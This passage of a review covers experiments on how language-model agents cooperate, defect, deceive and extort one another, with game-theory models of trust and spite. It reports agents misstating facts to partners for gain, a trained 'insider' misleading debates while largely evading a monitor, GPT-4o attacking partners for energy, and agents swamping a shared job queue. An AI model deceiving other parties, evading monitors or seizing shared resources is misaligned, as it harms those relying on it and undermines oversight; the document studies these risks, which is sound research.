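The overall rates need particular caution. The nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against scripted strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. Smaller models such as GPT-5 Nano also played against each other, so the rates partly reflect differences in opponents. The difference in how the models answered cooperation (93% versus 2%) is much too large to dismiss for these reasons.

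These rates also do not follow a steady trend as models improve. Among the small OpenAI models, cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% with version 2.0 to 56.8% with version 3. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. When a principal replaces one model version with the next, other parties may therefore face a very different negotiating partner.

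Tewolde and colleagues told each model they tested to maximise its own points. Their six agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, the last both with and without extended reasoning. The agents played four social dilemmas against every combination of opponents. In single-round games, all the newer models defected almost every time, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time except in the public goods game.

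On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation, the average payoff rose from 0.07 in single rounds to 0.59 when the same agents met repeatedly with δ = 0.8. When partners changed every round, the average was only 0.32, although each agent could see its new partner's recent moves. The average fell to 0.23 when agents were shown more, including how their partner's earlier partners had behaved.

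The models mostly explained their choices in terms of their own payoffs, so their cooperation looks like the self-interested kind that the theory describes. But the experiment doesn't test the threshold. Tewolde and colleagues varied δ between 0.7 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma and found little effect under repetition. With their payoffs, grim trigger also requires a δ of at least 0.5, and every value they tried was above that.

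In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated more with fixed partners than with changing ones, while the language models as a group cooperated slightly less with fixed partners. Three of the five models cooperated nearly all the time in both conditions, which suggests that they cooperated more out of habit than from calculation about future meetings.

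### Does reasoning make agents free-ride?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that models that reason at length before answering find the profitable defection more often. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game with 20 tokens each and a growth factor of 1.6. In each round, the agents also chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. The prompt gave them no goal, and the agents' labels changed every round.

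An agent counted as a free-rider in any round in which it contributed five tokens or fewer. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini did so 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B never did. Llama contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff because nothing enforced cooperation in the group without sanctions.

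The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers ran o1-preview only once, and o3-mini, another reasoning model, free-rode between 0% and 30% of the time depending on how much it reasoned, but the rate did not rise steadily with more reasoning. Later work suggests that reasoning models are not generally less cooperative. Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models without extended reasoning defected too. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) compared 41 openly available models in six games and found that reasoning versions were on average no less cooperative than non-reasoning ones.

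More plausibly, reasoning helps a model pursue whatever goal its training and prompt have given it. A selfish goal leads to defection in a single-round game, but it can lead to cooperation in a repeated game if the model infers that its partner will respond to its choices.

### Shared lakes and power supplies

A shared resource adds another problem, because agents must predict how much they can take without ruining it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in one lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. The group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, but the resource collapses if fewer than five tons remain. Two other versions, about grazing and pollution, use the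 same arithmetic.

GPT-4o did best of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested, keeping the resource alive for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Most of the others never managed it. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33.3%, although in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. Communication reduced overuse by 21%. Piatti and colleagues attributed most failures to the models' inability to foresee the long-term effects of their catches, so a collapse does not necessarily show that the agents were selfish.

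Several newer models do better. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tests a version in which each agent also needs seven tons a round to survive. When agents could not make binding rules, groups of GPT-5.4 Mini agents lasted all 12 rounds without a death in every run. GPT-5.4 Nano did so in 80% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 60% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. Each model had only five runs, and the survival requirement makes these figures only loosely comparable with those from 2024.

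The results suggest that foresight matters as much as restraint. GPT-5.4 Mini groups took 35 tons a round on average, exactly the minimum that five agents need. But when the lake's capacity gradually shrank to 65 tons, so that survival required saving in advance, the same model failed in every run. Mistral Large 3 groups never overfished the standard lake, yet they lost members to starvation in every run. A fishery can collapse because of defection or poor planning, and telling them apart requires looking at individual catches.

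*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that defection depended on scarcity. Four agents from the same model family (GPT, Gemini or Grok) drew electricity from a shared reserve, each instructed to keep its own operations running. Agents from all three families preserved the reserve as long as demand stayed within its maximum replenishment rate. Under greater scarcity they overdrew it, which protected their current supply but damaged their supply in later rounds.

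### Identical agents

In Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all defected at the same time, which lowered their total rewards. This result is evidence against the idea that copies of a model should cooperate because they choose alike.

If all the agents reason alike and each plans to defect just before the others, they defect at the same time and none has a cooperating partner to exploit. Each then gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 5 it hoped for. More varied agents would have defected at different times. Anthropic does not report how many rounds the agents played or whether they knew which round was the last, so the result does not show whether backward induction caused the timing.

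### From games to deployed agents

Much of this evidence comes from payoff tables, which look little like an agent's real work. Language models have probably been trained on many textbook discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is one reason the models performed best in that game. A model may therefore repeat a familiar answer without having any general tendency to cooperate or defect. Deployed agents also have tools, ambiguous instructions and principals with real money at stake. Affonso acknowledges that nobody has yet shown whether the patterns in the 38 games hold in such settings.

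Kumar and colleagues measured how 41 models behaved in games, then put the same models into teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. Behaviour in the games helped predict the reports' accuracy, quality and completeness, even after the researchers controlled for model size and several measures of ability. Models that took more from a common pool in a team-production game did worse on all three.

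Other associations were less consistent. Models that made more effort in a coordination game wrote more accurate but less complete reports, and models that extracted more from an ordinary shared resource wrote reports that scored higher for quality. The games evidently measure something that matters outside them, but more cooperative models did not always write better reports. The teams also had a common goal, so the study is better evidence about teamwork than about restraint between rivals.

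Anthropic's job-queue experiment comes closer to a real conflict over resources, and the task looks like ordinary computer administration. The agents flooded the system with background programs that asked for access 30 times a second. Each agent had a reason to ask more often while the others were doing so, and together they made the service almost useless, with 117 jobs accepted from 2.4 million requests. These figures come from a single run. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum for agreeing on rules might prevent the problem, depending on the model and its instructions.

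Willis and colleagues cite a similar case outside the laboratory, in which crawlers, programs that collect web pages, were gathering AI training data from small code-hosting sites and sent so much traffic that some of the sites went down. Each crawler operator gained by downloading quickly, but all of them lost access when a site failed. However, the crawlers may have just followed fixed rules, in which case their operators chose to defect.

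## Deception between agents

A lie only works if the receiving agent believes it. Whether an agent benefits from lying therefore depends on how far its interests differ from the receiver's and on how many other senders tell the truth.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not in itself make the sender worse off, the receiver cannot check it and it does not bind the sender to anything. The main result of *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) is that the receiver can learn less from such messages the further apart the two parties' interests are.

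Suppose agent S knows how many hours of computing time its job needs, and agent R decides how many to grant. The need is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 hours. R wants to grant exactly what the job needs, while S wants 10 hours more as a safety margin. If R believed whatever number S reported, S would add 10 to the true number. R would learn to subtract 10, S would start adding 20, and soon R could no longer infer the need from S's reports.

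R can still trust a vaguer message. Suppose S says only "small" or "large", with the dividing line at 30 hours. R then grants 15 hours for a small job and 65 for a large one, the middle of each range. If a job needs 20 hours, S would like 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so S has no reason to exaggerate. If a job needs exactly 30, S would like 40, which is equally far from both grants, so the dividing line has to be at 30.

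If S wants *b* extra hours, the line between small and large jobs is at 50 − 2*b*. Once *b* reaches 25, no such line exists, so S would call every job large and R would learn nothing. When their interests are closer, S can credibly use more categories, up to the largest whole number *n* for which 2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* is below 100.

| Extra hours S wants | Most categories S can credibly use |
|---|---|
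| 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 25 or more | 1 |

These are upper limits, because there is always another equilibrium in which S says anything at all and R ignores it.

The receiver loses information in this model, but the sender never fools it, because the receiver knows exactly how their interests differ. A lie can usually succeed only if the receiver is unsure what kind of sender it is dealing with.

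### How many liars trust can survive

Suppose half of all offers in a market are good. A share *q* of senders always say "good", and the rest report truthfully. A receiver gains 4 by accepting a good offer and loses 6 by accepting a bad one. If *p* is the chance that the offer is good, accepting yields an expected gain when 4*p* > 6(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.6.

All the good offers come with the message "good", and so does a share *q* of the bad ones. The chance that an offer described as good really is good is therefore

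0.5/(0.5 + 0.5*q*) = 1/(1 + *q*).

This falls to 0.6 when *q* reaches two thirds. A receiver that trusts the message gains 2 − 3*q* per offer on average, counting rejected offers as zero.

| Share of liars | Chance that "good" is true | Average gain from trusting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 1/5 | 83% | 1.4 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 60% | 0 |
| 4/5 | 56% | −0.4 |

Above two thirds, the receiver does better to refuse every offer. Both the liars and the honest senders then sell nothing, because the receiver cannot tell the honest senders' good offers from the liars' bad ones.

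Until then, lying is more profitable than honesty, because a liar sells every offer while an honest sender sells only the half that are good. In a large market, one more liar hardly changes *q*, so the senders face a social dilemma in which the shared resource is the receivers' trust.

The threshold also depends on the stakes. If the receiver gains *G* from a good offer and loses *L* on a bad one, it stops trusting the sender when *q* reaches *G*/*L*. For an agent that could gain 4 or lose 40, the threshold is one liar in ten.

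Even a receiver that reasons perfectly will accept some lies, so an agent that falls for one has not necessarily made a mistake. When half the senders are liars, a third of the offers such a receiver accepts are bad, but it still does better than it would by refusing every offer.

### Agents that deceive

There is some evidence that language-model agents misreport facts when it benefits them, even if nobody tells them to. Huang and colleagues had two agents, playing drones, explore a grid in which each cell was worth between −1 and 2 points. Only the first agent could see the values. It told the second what the target cells were worth, the second picked one, and the first then chose from those that remained. Both were told to maximise the team's score first and their own score second.

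The first agent misstated 72 of 128 values, including some in each of the eight runs. Most often it reported a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2. In one round it described a cell worth 2 as worth 0 and a cell worth 1 as worth 2. Its partner went to the cell worth 1, and the first agent took the cell worth 2. The team scored 3, as it would have with honest reports, so the lie helped the first agent without breaking its instructions.

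Huang and colleagues do not report a comparison in which the first agent had nothing to gain, so it is unclear how many of the false values were mistakes. At least one looks like a mistake, because the agent described a hazard worth −1 as worth 1, which gave it no obvious advantage and could have lowered the team's score.

In hidden-role games, the rules require some players to deceive. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana et al., 2025) had language models play 100 games of Werewolf. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who try to kill another player each night. By day, all the survivors debate and can vote to exile a suspect. Among the honest players, or villagers, the seer can secretly learn one player's role each night, and the doctor can protect someone from the werewolves. The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 had no winner.

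These numbers say less about the werewolves' skill at lying than they seem to, because werewolves have a big advantage in a game of this size. If the players exiled someone at random every day and the doctor never saved anyone, the werewolves would win about 77% of games and the villagers about 23%. The results are better evidence that the villagers were bad at finding liars, since a seer, a doctor and a daily debate should have lifted them above that baseline. (The paper's figures for how often werewolves lied are inconsistent, ranging from 31% of their turns to 56 of 74 statements, so the win counts are more reliable.)

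### Agents that fall for lies

Anthropic tested how well Claude models cope with a dishonest source. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on four scouts whose reports partly overlapped. The researchers scripted one scout to lie at a fixed rate and did not tell the listener that any source might be unreliable. In principle, the listener could still identify the liar, because a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

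Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 0.85 as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62. Newer models generally did better. But the scout was an easy opponent because it was scripted and didn't argue for its claims. A cleverer liar could lie only about matters that no other scout reports on, leaving no contradictions to find.

A single model arguing for a wrong answer can make a group debate less accurate. In the usual format, several models answer a question separately, read each other's reasoning, revise their answers over a few rounds and then vote. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave one of three models a wrong answer to defend. The group's accuracy fell by 10% to almost 40%, depending on the model and the subject. GPT-4o was the most resistant. Longer debates of up to nine rounds didn't help, because models that had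 switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Warning the group about a possible adversary helped some models but not others.

Those models are now old, but a group of small recent ones proved just as vulnerable. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an "insider" to mislead three honest agents. The honest agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B and the insider on a smaller model. The honest agents got 69% of difficult multiple-choice questions right without the insider and 25% with it. Only the honest agents' answers counted, so the insider could lower the score only by changing those answers.

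Training made the insider much more damaging. When Ju and colleagues tried the untrained adversary from *When collaboration fails*, by Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, accuracy fell only to 56%. The trained insider was also harder to catch. A monitoring model that read the transcripts identified it in 13% of debates, but the same monitor flagged an agent in 20.5% of debates that had no insider.

In a second game, where agents had to agree on a number, the attack failed against agents running on Gemma-3-12B. It also failed when the insider could talk to only one of the honest agents, which suggests that restricting who can talk to whom might limit the damage.

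Groups of agents can also lose correct answers when none of them is lying. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that models often abandoned correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, Grok-4.20 was among the least accurate of three models and changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases, yet another model, Qwen-VL, credited Grok's reasoning for 324 of its own changes. A model can sound certain whether or not it is right, so its confidence alone is not good evidence for its answer.

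Better reasoning could help agents deceive as well as resist deception. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models hold on to their initial beliefs more firmly, but also become much more persuasive when others can read their reasoning.

### Why general suspicion is no cure

One defence against deceptive agents is to make other agents less trusting. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* (Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues, 2026), a leader agent running on GPT-4o mini had to calculate the pressure loss in a pipe while an adviser argued for a wrong friction formula. Without a warning, the leader accepted the wrong formula every time. It rejected the formula in 47% of trials when the prompt warned about misleading advice, and in 63% when the prompt added that the adviser had been wrong before.

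However, the adviser in these trials was always wrong, so a leader that rejected all advice would have had a perfect score. Wiesmeier and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In the market with one liar for every four honest senders, a receiver that refuses every offer is never deceived, but it gives up an average gain of 1.4 per offer. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody sees the good deals it rejects.

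Psychologists use a task called a hidden profile to study the opposite failure, in which a group ignores what one member knows. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents must choose between three places to go in an emergency. North Hill is the right choice, but the facts that all four agents know count against it. Each agent also knows something the others don't. One knows that the river is almost up to the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire is blocking the truck. The group can rule out West City and East Town only by putting these facts together.

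Anthropic ran a version with four agents and two options, 400 times per model. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance and consistent with relying on the misleading facts they all shared. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

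The scout and hidden-profile tasks call for opposite habits. An agent that believes only what two sources confirm would do well against the lying scout, but in a hidden profile it would ignore every decisive fact, because only one agent holds each of them. An agent that always gives a lone dissenter the benefit of the doubt would do well in a hidden profile but badly against the scout. Anthropic concludes that making an agent more sceptical in general would fix one failure and make the other worse.

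In hidden-profile tasks, where the relevant facts are split among agents, groups probably fail mainly because agents don't share what they know, rather than because they distrust each other. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, Li and colleagues found that groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. When they made every agent begin by disclosing everything it knew, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups on a subset of 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. The agents evidently believed each other's facts once they heard them.

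Making the agents more combative did not reliably help. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents to be confrontational, no group reached a correct majority. Telling only one of four agents to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

Training experiments give the most direct evidence of a trade-off between resisting misinformation and accepting correction. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained some models only to resist persuasion, some only to accept it, and others to do each when appropriate. The models trained only to resist withstood misinformation better but also rejected good corrections, while those trained only to accept were too easily misled. On a test with equal amounts of good and bad persuasion, balanced training raised average accuracy from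 48.9% to 63.9%.

Models with the balanced training changed their answer when the alternative seemed more plausible to them than their own. How confident the other model sounded mattered much less. This is better than general suspicion or trust, but it depends on the model's existing knowledge, so it wouldn't help a buyer decide whether a stranger's dataset is complete.

### Verification

An agent that can check a claim directly doesn't have to decide whom to trust. Suppose the receiver in the market can pay *c* points to find out whether an offer is good before accepting it. Checking saves it 6 points on each bad offer, so checking is better than trusting if *c* is below 6*q*/(1 + *q*). With one liar in five senders, that limit is 1 point per offer.

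Checking can also restore trade when the receiver no longer trusts senders. If four fifths of senders lie, the receiver refuses any offer it cannot check. If checking costs less than about 2.2 points, the receiver gains by doing it, and honest senders can sell their good offers again.

But if receivers checked every offer, lying would no longer benefit senders, so they would stop, and checking would no longer be worth the effort. Some lying is therefore likely to persist wherever checking takes a lot of effort and receivers decide case by case whether to do it.

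Some kinds of work take much more effort to check than others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that programs can often check an agent's software, whereas checking its legal work takes a qualified practitioner. An agent that can redo the work itself may need only a little encouragement to check it. In the pipe experiment, when Wiesmeier and colleagues dropped the instruction to be concise and told the leader to be authoritative or collaborative, the leader rejected the wrong formula in up to 87% of trials. They suspect that a leader that writes longer responses is more likely to solve the problem itself before considering the advice.

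The second drone had no such option, because it couldn't see the grid and received information about it only from the first drone. A direct channel from the coordinator, which chose the target cells, would probably have prevented the deception more reliably than any amount of suspicion on the second drone's part.

### Independent sources

A receiver that cannot check a claim directly can compare several sources. Suppose two senders, each a liar with probability *q*, independently report on the same offer. If either says "bad", the offer is bad, because only honest senders say so. If both say "good", the chance that they are right is 1/(1 + *q*²), and the receiver can trust them until *q* reaches about 82%, compared with 67% for one sender and about 87% for three.

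This improvement depends on the senders being independent. If they are copies of one agent and both lie whenever either does, the second report adds nothing and the chance returns to 1/(1 + *q*).

Debate weakens independence even among honest agents. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared a simple vote on three models' first answers with a vote after debate. Debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point for two of the three models, and the gain for the third was inconclusive. It also consistently increased the share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer. A receiver that treats unanimity as strong evidence would therefore be more likely to accept a wrong answer after a debate than before it.

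Some models do at least as well without talking to each other. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of Qwen2.5-7B that debated got 60.7% of a set of hard questions right, while the same model checking its own work alone got 66.7%. It is sensible to record each agent's answer before it sees the others' answers, at least for questions that each agent can answer alone.

Agents need discussion to solve hidden profiles, and the structure of that discussion affects how often they succeed. Li and colleagues tried a procedure in which each agent first shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option may be wrong. After two rounds, the agents sum up the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, then vote. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the agents were honest, so the results do not show how well the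 procedure would work with a liar in the group.

Ju and colleagues tested four defences against a lying insider. Three were filters that limit a message's influence based on how much its answer differs from the others, its confidence or its content. For the fourth, the researchers trained the honest agents on debates with an earlier version of the insider, rewarding them for giving the same answers they had given without it. The table shows the honest agents' accuracy.

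| Defence | Without insider | With insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 25% |
| Filter on answers | 68% | 46% |
| Filter on confidence | 68% | 32% |
| Filter on content | 68% | 37% |
| Training against the insider | 71% | 69% |

The filters had almost no negative effect on these debates. But in the game where agents try to agree on a number, the content filter reduced the share of games that ended in agreement from 46% to 25% when there was no attacker.

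Training worked far better, and it also protected the agents against a different persuasive model. But Ju and colleagues did not retrain the insider to get around the new defence, as a determined attacker would. The trained agents also did well without an insider, but debate may add so little accuracy that agents that ignored each other's arguments would do about as well.

### Costly signals

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows how a sender can make a claim believable by doing something that would take more money or effort if the claim were false. If it takes the same amount either way, a liar can usually do it too.

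A deposit can drive liars out of a market while keeping honest senders in it. Suppose a sender earns 2 from each sale and puts down a deposit of 5, which it loses if buyers judge the offer to be bad. If buyers expose half of all bad offers, a liar expects to lose 2.5 per bad sale, which is more than it earns. If buyers wrongly reject one good offer in ten, an honest sender expects to lose 0.5 and still makes 1.5 per sale.

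Other signals have become less informative now that language models can produce them. A long, careful argument used to be some evidence of good faith because it took a person hours to write, but a model can write an equally long one for a false claim in seconds. The insider in the debates also had nothing to lose if the others detected it.

Records of past conduct can also discourage lying, but they require partners to recognise an agent when they meet it again. A deposit that an agent forfeits for lying works even between strangers, provided that someone trustworthy holds the money and can judge whether the claim was true. Deposits therefore cannot discourage a lie that nobody will ever be able to expose.

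## Spite, extortion and threats

A spiteful agent will give up some of its own payoff to make another agent worse off, so it is harder to deter with a deposit than an agent that wants to keep its money. Agents that use extortion or threats usually want a payment or a concession, and they pressure the other agent with the prospect of a loss to get it.

### Spite in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose again that A maximises its own payoff minus α times B's. A then values the four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma as follows.

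| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 − 3α | −5α |
| **A defects** | 5 | 1 − α |

If B plays grim trigger, the same calculation as before gives the discount factor that A needs in order to cooperate:

δ ≥ (5 − (3 − 3α))/(5 − (1 − α)) = (2 + 3α)/(4 + α).

A spiteful agent gains more by defecting and loses less when cooperation ends. If A defects once, A gains 2 extra points and B loses 3, which is worth 2 + 3α to A. Afterwards both agents lose 2 points in every round, but A values B's loss at 2α points, so A's net loss is only 2 − 2α per round. The last column of the table gives the average length of the game if δ is the chance of another round.

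| α | Value of defecting once | Cost of each later round | δ needed | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 0.65 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| 0.75 | 4.25 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | no end |

At α = 1, A doesn't mind if cooperation ends, so B has nothing to threaten it with. If both agents have α = 1, the game is zero-sum and no cooperation survives. If only A does, B can still get some cooperation by accepting a bad deal. For example, A defecting every other round remains an equilibrium if both agents are patient enough.

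Mild spite is hard to detect in a long relationship. With δ = 0.8, a spiteful agent cooperates as steadily as an indifferent one until its α passes about 0.55. Milder spite shows only when the relationship becomes less valuable, because the spiteful agent then defects sooner than an indifferent one would.

Spite also makes open conflict more attractive. A fight that would destroy 3 points on each side is a net loss of 3 for an indifferent agent but only 1.5 for an agent with α = 0.5. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk add that winning is worth more to a spiteful agent because the loser ends up with less.

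### Where spite could come from

An agent that harms another at a loss to itself can still come out ahead if there are few agents. Suppose it gives up 1 point to destroy 3 of another agent's. If there are only two agents, it ends up 2 points ahead. If there are 100, the other 99 lose an average of 0.03 points each, and the spiteful agent falls almost a full point behind their average. The attack puts it ahead of that average only when there are fewer than four agents. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, note that relative payoffs decide which strategies spread in very small populations, which can lead to the evolution of spite.

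Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that AI systems could acquire malevolent traits, though most of their essay is about human leaders who are manipulative, narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic. They reason that psychopathy and sadism evolved in some people, so these traits probably brought an advantage in some circumstances. Training that pits many AI agents against each other could then favour similar behaviour. They also worry that AI systems might inherit a malevolent person's readiness to carry out threats or reluctance to compromise.

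This argument shows that malevolent AI is possible, but provides little evidence of how likely it is. A trait can persist in a population without helping those who have it. Althaus and Baumann themselves are unsure how far the idea of malevolence applies outside humans.

Macé and colleagues are more specific about how training could produce spite. They describe four routes:

- **Reward.** If developers keep only the agent with the highest score, lowering the others' scores is as good as raising one's own. This recreates the conditions of a very small population.
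- **Commitment.** Other agents may give in more readily to an agent that they expect to fight whatever the cost.
- **Imitation.** A model trained on human behaviour may copy people who retaliate even when it brings them nothing.
- **Faulty generalisation.** Agents that learn grim trigger may never need to carry out the punishment during training, so nothing corrects a tendency to punish too harshly.

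Imitation seems the most relevant route for language models, since they learn so much from human text. That text probably contains more vengeance than indiscriminate cruelty. Macé and colleagues note that people rarely want to harm everyone but very often want to punish wrongdoers, sometimes in ways that make little sense as deterrence. A vengeful agent has an α of zero towards partners that cooperate and a positive α towards those that have wronged it. Its behaviour would look like ordinary reciprocity until it could take revenge at its own expense, with no future rounds and nobody watching.

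According to a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, described in PC Gamer's *Deliberately giving AI a dose of evil may make it less evil*, the personas that language models adopt can unexpectedly develop traits such as "evil". But a model that sounds evil might still refuse to accept a loss to itself in order to harm another agent.

Attacks are also weak evidence of spite. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put pairs of agents in a simulation where energy was running out. GPT-4o attacked its partner in 83.3% of trials, while the other five models, including two Claude models, never attacked. Before one attack, the agent wrote: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." It attacked to take its partner's energy, so its α may well have been zero. When the prompt presented the situation as a game, GPT-4o attacked in only 16.7% of trials. (All the attack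 rates are multiples of one sixth, so there may have been as few as six trials per condition.)

Macé and colleagues suggest preventing spite by scoring agents on their own results instead of their rank, giving them some reward for helping others, and removing spiteful examples from the training data. A less spiteful agent may get worse deals from rivals who no longer expect it to fight back. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals may be unable to tell how spiteful an agent is. They are not confident that developers could reduce spite in an AI system whose alignment had failed in other ways.

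### How extortion works

An agent can profit from another's weak position without being spiteful. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can force an unequal division of the gains. The extorter needs to remember only the last round, and chooses a probability of cooperating for each of that round's four possible outcomes.

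An agent's surplus is its average payoff minus 1, the payoff from mutual defection. With the right four probabilities, A can make its surplus a fixed multiple of B's, whatever B does. This multiple is the extortion factor. Press and Dyson called such strategies "zero-determinant" because a determinant in their proof becomes zero. The next table gives one such strategy with an extortion factor of 3.

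| Last round | A's surplus minus 3 × B's | Chance that A cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 22/26 (85%) |
| Only A cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 13/26 (50%) |
| Only B cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Dividing the middle column by 26 gives the probability that A changes its move. If A has just cooperated, it switches to defection with probability 4/26 or 13/26, depending on what B did. If A has just defected, it switches to cooperation with probability 7/26 or 0, again depending on what B did.

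Hilbe and colleagues give a simple proof that this works. In a long game, A must stop cooperating about as often as it starts, because it can't stop twice without starting again in between. The switches balance only if the middle column averages zero over the whole game, so A's average surplus is three times B's.

If B always cooperates, A cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. A then averages 41/11 (about 3.73) and B averages 21/11 (about 1.91). B's surplus of 0.91 is the largest it can get, so full cooperation is its best reply. If B always defects, both agents average 1.

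A greedier extorter leaves its victim less reason to cooperate, as these scores against full cooperation show.

| Extortion factor | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 |
| Without limit | approaches 4.33 | approaches 1 |

Extortion works best on a victim that simply adjusts its behaviour to improve its own score. Press and Dyson simulated such a victim against an extorter with an extortion factor of 5. In all ten runs they show, the victim improved its score in small steps until it cooperated fully, which gave the extorter its maximum score. A victim with a longer memory does no better, because the extorter's score depends only on how the victim plays on average after each outcome that the extorter remembers.

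### Refusing to pay

A victim that understands the extortion can instead refuse to cooperate. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If B refuses, B loses 0.91 per round and A loses 2.73, so A may settle for a lower factor. Refusing achieves nothing if A's strategy is fixed and nobody is watching the results.

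Tit-for-tat automatically resists extortion because it is a zero-determinant strategy with a factor of 1, which forces the two players' scores to be equal. If A's extortion strategy also forces A's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 to be three times B's, both surpluses must be zero, so A gets only 1. In *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, Young (2017) found that tit-for-tat is also an efficient defence when the players move in turn.

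Spite also protects an agent from extortion. Each point of surplus B gains gives A three, so B prefers to refuse if its α is above 1/3. In general, an extorter with factor χ can exploit only victims whose α is below 1/χ. Spite could therefore be useful as a commitment, even though it makes ordinary cooperation harder.

Some language models already play in ways that suggest they would be hard to extort. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, played much like tit-for-tat in Affonso's games. If it responded to the factor-3 extorter's moves at the rates Affonso measured, the extorter would average about 1.29 and Claude about 1.10. These averages are calculated rather than observed, and the rates come from ten-round games. A model might learn to give in if it played hundreds of rounds or was instructed to maximise its own score.

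### Extorters in a population

An extorter's success against one victim doesn't mean that extortion will spread. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) points out that two extorters never cooperate again once both have defected, so each ends up with a payoff of 1 per round. In a population of factor-3 extorters, even an agent that always cooperates does better, getting 1.91 per round against each of them.

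Adami and Hintze show that a strategy can win its matches and still fail to spread. They use a related zero-determinant strategy, which holds every partner's average score at 2. Its opponent, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move if that move did well and changes it otherwise. The zero-determinant player wins each match by about 2.46 to 2. But win-stay, lose-shift players score 3 against each other, while zero-determinant players score only 2 among themselves. As agents copy whatever scores best, win-stay, lose-shift takes over.

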